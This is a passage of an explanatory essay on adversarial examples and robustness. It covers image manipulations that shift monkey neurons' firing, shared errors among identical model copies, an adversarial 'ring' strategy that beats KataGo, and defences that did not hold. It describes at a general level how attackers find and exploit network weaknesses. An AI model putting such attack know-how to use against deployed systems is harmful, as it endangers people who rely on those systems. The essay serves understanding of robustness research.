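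2. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to the responses and used it to alter new photographs. The aim was to change the sites' activity in a chosen pattern and leave the rest of their activity alone.
3. On the second day, they showed the monkey both the original and the altered photographs.

The typical shift in the chosen direction was 2.7σ, and a site's whole normal range is roughly 4σ. In one example, the original photographs made a site fire between 54 and 294 times a second, and the altered ones raised the average to 514. The researchers also reproduced a recognisable MIT logo as a pattern of activity across six sites, using a separate set of pictures for each of the logo's eleven columns.

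The control was far from perfect. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the side effects on single pictures, and 4.9 times as large when averaged over pictures. The results were consistently worse than the network predicted. Even in a simulation where another part of the same network stood in for the monkey, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was still five times worse than predicted. Approximate knowledge of a system is therefore much less useful to an attacker than its actual weights.

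*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports another obstacle, which is that a network that predicts neurons' responses to natural images well may still be bad at controlling those responses. Control also depends on the choice of network. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince and others which found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control than ordinary ones.

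A change in neurons' activity does not show that the animal was fooled. Gaziv and colleagues did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different, and ten sites are a tiny part of an area with about 10 million neurons. To explain why vision seems robust when single neurons are sensitive, Guo and colleagues suggest that vision may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining many of them. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) did try to change monkeys' behaviour, but Guo and colleagues point out that its alterations were clearly visible.

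People would probably look more fragile if attackers knew more about human brains, but nobody knows whether they would look as fragile as today's models. Even if they did, that would do little to reassure someone who runs a model, because attackers already have this kind of knowledge about models but not about people.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Courts and companies often guard against error by asking more than one source. Suppose three witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them are:

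3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Three identical copies of one model always err together, so their majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement may make people too confident in the answer.

Witnesses can also lose their independence. If they talk before they testify, one person's mistake can enter the others' memories as misinformation. Suppose that in half of all cases the witnesses have conferred and repeat what the first one said. The majority is then wrong in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of cases. Police can keep witnesses apart, but copies of a model share their weights from the start.

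Using several different models helps, though less than independent errors would, because perturbations computed for one network often fool others.

Shared errors also change how harm is distributed. If 1,000 human drivers each pass an unusual sign and have an independent 1% chance of misreading it, about ten will misread it. Suppose instead that 1,000 cars run identical software, which misreads 1% of sign designs whatever the angle or the light. If they all pass the same sign, and its design is chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten errors in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the risk that an attacker who can choose the design will pick one from the bad 1% and make all 1,000 cars misread the sign.

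Sharing weights also has an advantage, because once engineers find a correction that works, they can install it in every car, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

### Beaten at Go by a weak player

A program can have weaknesses like these even when it is far more skilled than any person, as the best programs for the board game Go are. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

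The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. Its most effective strategy lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the ring. A good amateur would see the threat coming. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

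KataGo is therefore much better than people at Go in general but much worse in this kind of position. A highly skilled program is not necessarily robust where people are. The failure is also hard to attribute to perception, because the rules define the position exactly and KataGo receives all of it.

Human champions may still have comparable blind spots, since nobody has searched for a professional's weaknesses the way the researchers searched for KataGo's, by playing as many training games as they liked against an opponent that never changed. But a professional who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game, while KataGo with fixed weights would lose to it again.

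*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, later tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made examples of the ring, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Go programs should be relatively easy to make robust, since the game is narrow, its rules are clear and the programs are already superhuman. Systems that handle open-ended text or traffic may be harder to defend.

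### If people can resist, can machines?

Conversely, people's resistance to an attack does not show that machines can easily learn to resist it. Amateurs who see through the ring show that such resistance is possible, which is the existence proof that Elsayed and colleagues had in mind. Their success does not show how difficult it would be to build that resistance into a network, or whether current training methods can produce it.

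Engineers would first need to know what protects people. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain might correct the errors of individual neurons by combining many of their signals. If it does, copying the behaviour of single neurons will not be enough. Some of people's apparent resistance may also come from attackers not understanding the brain well, which would leave engineers less to copy.

Making a network resistant to one kind of change can also make it worse at handling another. When Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on pictures with severely altered contrast, it was right about 55% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Training on noisy pictures only partly solved the problem of noise. One network reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy pictures used in training but only 77.5% on new ones with the same amount of noise. Researchers published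 hundreds of papers on defences between 2014 and 2019, but Ford and colleagues, writing in 2019, knew of only one whose robustness figures an independent group had confirmed.

Adversarially trained networks have improved since then, but even the strongest one Reznik and colleagues tested lost accuracy under attack. It also didn't categorise ambiguous pictures as people do, so a successful defence may not reproduce whatever makes human vision reliable.

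Some of what protects people from being fooled is easy to reproduce for a model. A stranger can't inspect a witness's brain and usually has few chances to mislead the witness. A developer can similarly keep a model's weights secret and limit how often a stranger may try to fool it. This doesn't require a better network, but the protection is largely lost if someone steals or publishes the weights.
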